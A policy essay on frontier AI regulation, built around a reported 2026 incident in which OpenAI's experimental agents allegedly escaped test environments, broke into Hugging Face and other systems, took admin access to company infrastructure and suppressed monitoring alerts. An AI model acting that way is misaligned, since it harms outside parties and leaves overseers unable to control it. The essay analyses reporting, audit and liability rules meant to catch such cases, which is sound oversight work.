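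SB 53 also did not cover incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, in which their own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, Mission Local reported. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because the reporting trigger is so narrow, the state cannot tell whether a company that reports nothing had no incident, had one below the threshold, or broke the law.

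### The report to the European AI Office

OpenAI reported the intrusion to the European AI Office, although the AI Act's definition of a serious incident probably did not require it to. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI finds only harm to property plausible in the Hugging Face case, and "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects. EU lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems set up for particular uses and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models.

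The European Commission filled much of the gap with guidance. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, uses similar wording. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so companies have good reason to follow its interpretation. California's emergency office had no comparable way to widen a definition set by statute.

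However, it is hard to know how much the European duty contributed to OpenAI's decision. The AI Office could not fine providers until 2 August. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded the public software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

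The Act's scope is also in doubt, because it applies most clearly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that played the largest part in the intrusion. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI considers Sol the more natural basis for a report, which would then have to cover the internal model too. If a future intrusion involves only unreleased models, a provider could argue that it has no duty to report it to the AI Office.

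### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

A month after its announcement, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by covering frontier models during training and evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. The company had opposed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, and had not supported SB 53 until the governor signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

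OpenAI proposed defining those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" means that developers would have to report even without proof of loss. But the definition would leave out a model that escapes its test environment without threatening anyone else's data, as well as an attack on the developer itself. A regulator would surely want to know about an attack like the one California alleges, in which OpenAI's experimental agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.

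Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticised OpenAI's handling of its safety plan, welcomed the specific proposal because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a more cynical reading, in which OpenAI advertises how capable its unreleased models are and then takes credit for restraint. Both may be right. The proposal came in the last days of the legislative session, and the legislature's definition was still unchanged in mid-September.

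OpenAI's disclosure shows how much the state depended on the company's goodwill. OpenAI published an account and let in outside investigators, though on restricted terms. Outsiders cannot count the incidents that a company chooses not to disclose. On 3 August, eighteen days before OpenAI made its own request, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

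### California v. OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the state's suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. It relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, which both work as prohibitions. In California, a public nuisance is broadly something, such as polluted water, that harms health or obstructs the use of property and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither law mentions AI, compute thresholds or critical safety incidents.

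The unfair competition claim is based largely on what OpenAI told the public. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company promised secure test environments and robust monitoring while deliberately removing safeguards from the models it was testing. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. For the nuisance claim, the office alleges that OpenAI endangered any computer connected to the internet by using a flawed environment to test models that it knew were hazardous.

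Much of the complaint concerns incidents that the state still knows little about. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the more than 80 losses of control it had admitted to, and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He mentions attacks on databases of widely used code, on informational websites and on foreign government health databases. According to Boone, he also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

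The state asks for abatement (an order to remove the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. An injunction could matter more than the money because it could set conditions on how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 doesn't do. A judge would then be writing safety rules for one company at a time, based on whatever technical evidence the two sides supply.

OpenAI denies that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. He also pointed to a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. The complaint contains only allegations, and a court can check the competing accounts of the subpoenas against the documents.

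SB 53's duty to report was specific enough that OpenAI could compare the event with the definition and conclude that it did not have to report it. The older prohibitions are broad enough to cover an event that no legislator had foreseen, but California did not use them until four months after the break-in. A court can in principle restrain a nuisance before it does damage, but the attorney general would have needed to know about the earlier escapes, and a reporting duty should have given him that information. Using the broad prohibitions to prevent harm therefore depends on the narrow duty to report.

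The suit may also make companies less willing to disclose. OpenAI published facts that SB 53 did not require it to publish, and the state has built part of its case on them. Another company's lawyers might well advise silence. LawAI, writing about the EU, suggests a "safe harbor" like the one used in aviation, which protects those who report incidents from sanctions. A reporting duty with a clear trigger would address the problem more directly, because companies would then face a penalty for staying silent. Full immunity seems too generous for a company that ignored repeated warnings, but a reduced penalty for prompt reporting would be easier to defend.

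### Would SB 1047 have covered the intrusion?

Wiener told Mission Local in September that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right about the reporting requirement. The bill would have required a developer to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting a covered model, according to the legislative digest on LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site. Its final text counted a model's autonomous behaviour, other than at a user's request, as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured.

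Under SB 1047, OpenAI could still have disputed whether a raid on test answers "demonstrably" increased the risk of a catastrophe, much as it could under SB 53's clause on deception. It could also have questioned whether the internal model was large enough for SB 1047 to apply. But the bill did not limit its early trigger to deception, so the state would have had a much stronger claim to a report.

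However, a report would not have stopped the attack. Calvin argues that the vetoed bill would also have required companies to take additional measures against loss of control. Those measures could plausibly have helped, but only if they had caught a failure that OpenAI's own monitoring missed. Wiener had told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. Governor Gavin Newsom's office responded to the later criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

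### How wide the trigger should be

California Governor Newsom began that update on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told state agencies to recommend amendments by mid-November, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers a range of losses of control and the recently reported events. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which his office published two days after the attorney general sued, announced recommendations, including expanded incident reporting, that still need legislation.

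LawAI has published a detailed proposal. Developers would have to report certain observable events when they occur, whether or not anyone is harmed:

- theft of unreleased model weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them
- a model getting past the limits that its developer has set
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously
- damage to or disruption of critical infrastructure

An engineer can usually tell whether one of these incidents has happened without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including smaller ones and those still in training. The Office of Emergency Services could add categories by regulation and, after an incident, compel records and testimony. Developers would also report near misses and anything else they believe is material to public safety.

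The agency's power to add categories may be the most valuable part, because the legislature wrote SB 53's definition less than a year before the event that the definition did not cover. An agency could have revised the list within months. But an agency could also extend a duty further than elected legislators would have chosen, so the statute would need to limit what the agency may add.

A list of individual events would miss some patterns. Schwab and colleagues, drawing on an earlier comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act, note that neither law has a way to combine related incidents that each fall below the threshold. One brief escape may be trivial, but OpenAI's 80 losses of control suggest that its test environments do not work.

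A wider trigger would produce more reports, and the state would have to sort the serious ones from the rest. This looks manageable because there are only a handful of frontier companies. Even if each had 80 incidents a year, the office would receive several hundred reports, and it could let companies submit minor ones in batches. The workload could grow quickly if agents become more numerous, but the state would then have more reason to know what the agents were doing.

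### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the disclosures that American legislatures can require, because it protects the right not to speak, including for companies. Courts ordinarily apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech with a particular content. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. But since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has applied a more lenient test to purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commerce. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

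In September 2024, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that reporting requirements in a California law, AB 587, probably violated the First Amendment. The law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court reasoned that these requirements went beyond facts about a product because they made a company express opinions on controversial subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

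A month before that ruling, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court considered a duty that looks more like an AI risk assessment. A California law required online businesses to assess the risk that children would encounter harmful content on their services, and to plan how to reduce it. The court found this requirement probably unconstitutional, even though businesses had to give the assessments to the attorney general only on request and the law kept them from the public.

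Incident reports fit the more lenient test best. A report that an agent entered another company's server without permission on a given date states a fact and requires no opinion from the company. Summaries of catastrophic risk are more open to challenge because they contain a company's judgment of how dangerous its own product is. A good reply is that both Californian cases concerned companies' views of other people's speech, whereas the risk that a model will attack a hospital's network is closer to product safety, where compulsory warnings are common. SB 53 also lets developers describe their approach in their own terms. Still, a court could find that a forecast of catastrophe is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

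This gives legislators a second reason to base reporting duties on observable events. LawAI's list consists mostly of facts, while SB 53's clause on deception requires a developer to concede that its model has materially increased catastrophic risk. Duties to secure a test environment and bans on releasing a dangerous model are less vulnerable to this objection because they regulate what a company does rather than requiring it to publish an opinion.

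## Duties to admit outside checks and to provide redress

A published risk report contains what the developer is willing to say. Outsiders can check its reasoning. METR, for instance, objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February report relied on a survey about model use whose sample size and framing made it weak evidence of the overall risk. But someone who has only the report cannot rerun a test, question the engineers or find a result that the company left out.

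Outside checks require access, and granting it is a separate duty from publishing information. A company could publish everything SB 53 requires and still lawfully turn away every outside examiner. Governor Newsom requested an expert report in the month he vetoed SB 1047. The resulting document, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach that included third-party evaluation. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, but SB 53 left them out, as Mission Local notes.

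### What different outsiders need

A regulator needs the legal power to demand records that a company would rather keep private, and staff who can interpret them. It doesn't need to publish much, because it can act on what it finds. An auditor compares a company's conduct with a rule or with the company's own plan, so it needs internal records and interviews more than access to the model.

An evaluator contracted to test a model needs access to it before release, ideally with the safeguards switched off, and enough time to design tests that suit it. Independent researchers choose their own questions. They need data or a model to study, freedom to publish, and some assurance that the company will not sue them or close their accounts for probing its product. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal safe harbors for third-party evaluators.

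*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides an evaluator's access into three parts, which are access to the model, information about it and time. It also defines three levels of access. At the lowest, known as black-box access, the evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each word, and gets substantial information about the model. At the highest, the evaluator can inspect all the internals, retrain the model and read comprehensive documentation.

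More access mainly reduces false negatives, in which a model has a dangerous ability that the tests miss. When a model refuses a request, an evaluator with access only to the commercial product may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard is hiding it. Evaluators also need enough time. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even for skilled evaluators, finding nothing in a week is weak evidence that a model is safe.

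MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. But the Code describes appropriate access as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, without saying when each applies. Charnock and colleagues propose matching these three standards to their three levels of access. Until the AI Office adopts this or a similar reading, a company can defend quite limited access as best practice.

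### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the provisions on safety frameworks, model reports and misleading statements. This duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant change from self-reported compliance and compares it with the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms.

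The Illinois General Assembly required the auditor to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

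The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

An auditor could give a clean report to a company with dangerous models and a weak framework, because the statute requires the auditor to check only whether the company followed the law and its own plan. The statute gives the auditor access to "materials" but does not mention models, so a company could argue that the auditor has no right to test them. The duty to report incidents is in a different part of the Act and falls outside the audit, although an auditor who examines how the company identifies incidents might well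 find an unreported one.

State officials may not see much more of the audit report than the public does. The Act lets them request the report but allows the company to keep its redactions. A separate clause exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's hands from public records requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to hold one, but the Act does not specify how they would get it.

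In Illinois, an unfavorable audit carries no penalty of its own, but the attorney general can sue over the underlying breach, and the auditor's report would be useful evidence. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that receives anything less than a positive audit must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month and justify rejecting any of them. The Act also bars an auditor from selling the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, and from auditing it for more than ten consecutive years. Illinois has no equivalent limits beyond its general rule on financial interests.

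Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply with an approved federal regime instead of the state's own requirements, but only if that regime also requires independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* finds no such condition in California's or New York's law.

### The European AI Office's power to test models

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It can do so when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint outside experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. It must give reasons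 for its request and set a deadline. A provider that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches its duty to evaluate its model.

Article 92 provides stronger access than Illinois does because the regulator picks the examiner, and the examiner can test the model as well as review the paperwork. But the AI Office may choose not to use this power, whereas every large developer in Illinois will face an audit each year. The doubt over whether the Act covers unreleased models also applies here.

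### Researchers' access to platform data

No frontier AI law gives independent researchers a right to examine models. The nearest precedent is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who study risks such as disinformation or harm to minors can obtain the platform's public data, and vetted researchers can also request internal data.

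To get a platform's internal data, a researcher applies to a national regulator and must show independence from commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, protect the data and promise to publish the results free of charge. The regulator, rather than the platform, decides whether the researcher qualifies, and then sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform can ask for changes only if it does not have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and it must then propose another way to meet the request.

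Researchers' access has mostly been slow to arrive so far. Their right to public data has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, but they could not request internal data until October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. That month the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. The platforms had strong reasons to resist, and the first fine came more than two years after the right took effect, a period in which a frontier AI developer may replace its leading model several times.

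An equivalent for frontier AI would have to cover use of the model itself as well as stored data. Researchers can study a platform from a copy of its records, but they need to run a model to study it, and its developer may withdraw it before they finish. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to the same model even after the company has replaced it, so that others can repeat the tests.

### Voluntary access and the inquiry at OpenAI

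Most outside checks on frontier developers still depend on the developers' consent. The US government's testing center, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, works through agreements with companies. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, but that Congress had not written it into law.

A company can also refuse outside checks. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The day that report was published, the company promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI. When Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic for logs of its models' security incidents, the company replied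 but did not release them, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what a company will concede to outside investigators. It sets out the terms of the inquiry that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to review more data.

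The investigators could examine events between 26 June and 13 July. They agreed not to examine the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. Incidents from earlier in training were out of scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators wrote that, apart from the redactions they marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

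The investigators took no payment. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they could not query the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They could not read so much material in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the intrusion, to analyse it. They acknowledged that they could not rule out having been misled by it.

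Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asked why OpenAI had allowed so little time and so narrow a scope. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but barely touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself thinks a thorough investigation should establish which safeguards were active at the time. The agreed terms did not let the investigators judge whether those safeguards had worked.

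OpenAI gave the investigators far more access than any law required, and they called the exercise an excellent precedent. Its weakness is that OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the questions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong copy of the report, suggested that lawmakers could compel companies to admit investigators once an incident passes a set level of severity. The public would then not have to rely on a company volunteering for scrutiny just after a serious failure.

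In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026). Permanent access would remove the limit of a few days. But the companies could still withdraw it, and the paper, *Who Can Say No?*, points out that outside evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.

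### Leaks, dependence and cost

Developers' most serious objection to outside access is that evaluators may leak what they see. An evaluator that can switch off a model's safeguards could use the model for an attack or lose control of it to someone who would. An evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally pass ideas between them.

At least one outside evaluator has already had security failures. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive model output. It found no sign that the hackers had read any of it. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public services from its internal ones.

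Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can let evaluators study a model's internals through a controlled interface without handing over its weights. They also suggest temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator does and secure reading rooms. These measures answer much of the objection, but some weaken the check. For example, an Illinois auditor who may not take notes will struggle to compare documents read on different days. A better rule would require each restriction to protect a specific secret and let the auditor report where a restriction hindered the audit.

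Evaluators' dependence on the companies they check is harder to fix. A voluntary evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be invited back, even if, like METR at OpenAI, it takes no money. METR shared its account of its own security failures with several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response. This was harmless in itself, but it shows how closely an evaluator has to work with the companies it checks. Illinois helps by guaranteeing that an evaluator will be invited each year, but the company still chooses and pays the evaluator. A firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even when its fee does not depend on the result.

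*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no private market for independent assurance exists yet, so the government should do the checking at first and later approve private firms to take over. An auditing profession is starting to form. AVERI, an auditing organisation that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026, has run a pilot audit and defined four levels of assurance, according to MINT Lab. But Illinois's duty begins in 2028, and independence is hard to guarantee when a few companies choose among a few auditors. A state could make auditors more independent at little cost by assigning them itself and billing the developer.

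Cost is the weakest of the three objections for companies of this size. The inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, which is 0.08% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer that Illinois would require to hire an auditor. Staff time is scarcer, because the engineers who can answer an auditor's questions are often the ones a company most wants working on the next model. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms, so that each evaluation does not begin with a negotiation. Longer evaluations may also delay releases. METR lists two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which its staff attacked the systems that monitor the company's own agents. They found new vulnerabilities in both, and neither exercise had to delay a product because the systems tested were internal.

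### Explanation and human review

Redress is a remedy owed to someone who has been harmed, such as an explanation, a correction, a review of the decision or compensation. Outside checks may prevent harm, but they don't provide redress, and the frontier laws offer almost none. SB 315 expressly gives private parties no right to sue, and its penalties go into a fund of the attorney general's office. The Act preserves remedies under other laws, so victims have to seek redress under those.

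Europe's oldest relevant rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. This amounts to a conditional ban, with exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must provide redress by letting the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

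A company can try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, which held that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it. Human review can still be a formality if the reviewer sees only the score and has neither the time nor the authority to disagree.

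Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human took part. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, in areas such as hiring, credit or education. A person who believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 gives no right to have the decision changed, but the explanation may reveal grounds to challenge it under another law.

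The organisation that made the decision owes this explanation, not the model's developer. A bank that builds a lending tool on a frontier model may be unable to say why the model rated an applicant poorly, because only the developer can examine the model's workings, and even the developer may not fully understand them. The EU has also postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems until December 2027, including the record-keeping that would support a good explanation.

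Colorado tried to go further than Article 86. A law its governor signed in May 2024 would have required companies that use AI in important decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters to give reasons for adverse decisions. People could also have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature first moved the starting date from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The new statute, SB 26-189, is narrower but keeps a right to correct data and seek human review, starting in January 2027.

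### Compensation through liability

Liability law lets a victim claim money from whoever caused the harm. The victim normally has to show an injury and that a fault or a defective product caused it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue such claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026.

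Claimants usually struggle to prove causation because the evidence is on the developer's servers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. A court may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but only for individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under it. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a companion proposal on fault-based claims against AI companies.

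Duties to keep records, report incidents and admit auditors can give claimants evidence they would otherwise lack. They could also weaken claims if a legislature let companies cite compliance as a defence. ARI argues that compliance with a federal regime should create neither immunity nor a presumption against liability. That seems right for laws like SB 53, under which a company writes much of the standard it must meet.

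Redress works best when the victim is identifiable, the loss is limited and the cause is traceable. If an algorithm wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can get a second decision, and if a developer's agents damage a company's servers, the company can recover its costs. Redress works badly for small harms spread over many people. If a model slightly distorts the information that millions of voters receive, no voter has a loss worth suing over, and few will know about the distortion.

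For the catastrophes that the frontier laws target, compensation fails in a more basic way. Money cannot bring back people killed with a biological weapon, and the developer may not have enough to cover the damage. Suppose a company with $2 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million, but the company can lose at most $2 billion, so its expected loss is $20 million. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore justify spending no more than $20 million on prevention, a twenty-fifth of what the risk warrants.

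Compulsory insurance could close part of that gap, though insurers have little data to price the risk with. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases, set to reflect the larger disaster the same conduct might have caused. A court could then penalise a developer for the danger before a disaster left no one to compensate. But this works only if a smaller accident comes first, and a model's first serious failure may be catastrophic.

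## Bans on particular uses of AI

A ban can make conduct unlawful before anyone is hurt, whereas people can claim compensation only after an injury. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans ten practices. Eight of the bans took effect on 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, added two on sexual images, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

| Practice | What an authority must show | Main exceptions |
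|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a person's behaviour, with significant harm at least likely | None listed |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Distorting behaviour through a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, with significant harm at least likely | None listed |
| Social scoring | A score built from behaviour or personality over time that leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | None listed |
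| Predicting crime | An assessment of a person's risk of offending based solely on profiling or personality | Support for a human assessment that already rests on objective facts |
| Scraping faces | Untargeted collection of images from the internet or CCTV for a facial recognition database | None listed |
| Reading emotions | Inferring a person's emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
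| Biometric categorisation | Inferring traits such as race, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling lawfully acquired data; some police work |
| Live biometric identification | Police use in a public place | Searches for certain victims, imminent threats to life, terrorism, suspects in serious crimes |
| Intimate images | A realistic depiction of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent | Some medical uses |
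| Child sexual abuse material | Material that meets the EU's existing definition | A defence under national law, for example for police work |

Violations of some bans are much harder to prove than others. An authority can prove untargeted scraping with evidence that a company used AI to gather images of faces indiscriminately for a recognition database. Proving manipulation requires it to establish the technique, a material distortion of someone's behaviour, a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and significant harm that followed or was reasonably likely. The authority need not show that the company intended harm, because the manipulation ban covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour.

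*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), an academic chapter, divides the bans into absolute and relative ones. The ban on live identification is the most heavily qualified. Police may use the technology for the listed purposes if national law allows it and a judge or independent authority approves. In an emergency, they may start using it before they apply for approval, but they must apply within 24 hours. The AI Act does not cover military and national security systems, or most research and testing before a system reaches the market.

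### Fines and enforcement in the EU

A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. That is more than twice the maximum for failing to evaluate a model. The omnibus lowered the maximum for mid-sized companies that break other parts of the Act, but not for those that engage in banned practices.

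Enforcement started slowly. Authorities could not impose these fines until 2 August 2025, six months after the first bans took effect. Every member state had to designate its authorities and a single point of contact by that date, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points still covered only eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority that was not yet on the list, but victims in those countries could not have used the list to find out where to complain.

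The GDPR already restricted one of these practices, the scraping of facial images. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority used it to fine Clearview AI, a US company with a vast database of scraped faces, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unlawful. A new ban on scraping faces does not make it easier to collect fines from such a company.

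The omnibus made the European AI Office the main enforcer for frontier developers. The office now has sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the EU's amending regulation, it can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy records and order access to systems. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day the company refuses to comply. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

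### The European ban on AI-made sexual images

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban on AI-made sexual images. Two months later, users of the social network X prompted Grok, a chatbot made by the frontier developer xAI, to undress women in many photographs. The Council, which represents the member states, added a ban to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament added its own version, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* recounts. The two reached a provisional deal by early May.

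The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons or edits, such as brightening a picture, that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. Consent has to be explicit and specific to the image. A company whose product is meant to make such images needs a reliable way to collect that consent and demonstrate it later.

Under the preamble, a general image model's safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. They must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, short of significant technical modification, and the company must respond when it learns of misuse. Because the state of the art can advance, a filter that passes this test in December 2026 could fail it a year later without any change in the law.

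The ban on *using* a system is narrower. It applies only to someone who uses the system in order to make the forbidden material, so producing an image by accident does not breach it. The Act calls users "deployers" and excludes personal, non-professional activity from the definition, so it is doubtful that the ban reaches a pupil who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photo. Criminal law is a surer way to act against the pupil, and the AI Act adds most by covering the company that supplied the tool.

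The preamble protects testers who check compliance by trying to make a system produce child sexual abuse material, where national law gives them a defence. Without that protection, a company would have to install safeguards that it could not lawfully test.

Companies must comply with the new bans before the Commission has settled how it interprets them. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report. Its non-binding guidelines on the first eight bans were also late, published on 4 February 2025, two days after those bans took effect, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

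### Texas and the proof of intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since 1 January 2026, bans some similar conduct, but most of its bans on private companies depend on the company's intent. A company may not develop or deploy an AI system in a way that is intentionally aimed at encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. It also may not develop or deploy one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, or with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights. The Act also bans systems whose sole intended purpose is to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

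The attorney general, who alone can enforce TRAIGA, has to infer intent from internal messages, design choices, marketing and the company's response to complaints. If a hiring tool rejected women twice as often as men, that disparity would be strong initial evidence under a law that looks at effects. TRAIGA, however, provides that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent, so the state would also need evidence that the company wanted the tool to reject women. The state would find little such evidence if the developer had never checked for bias.

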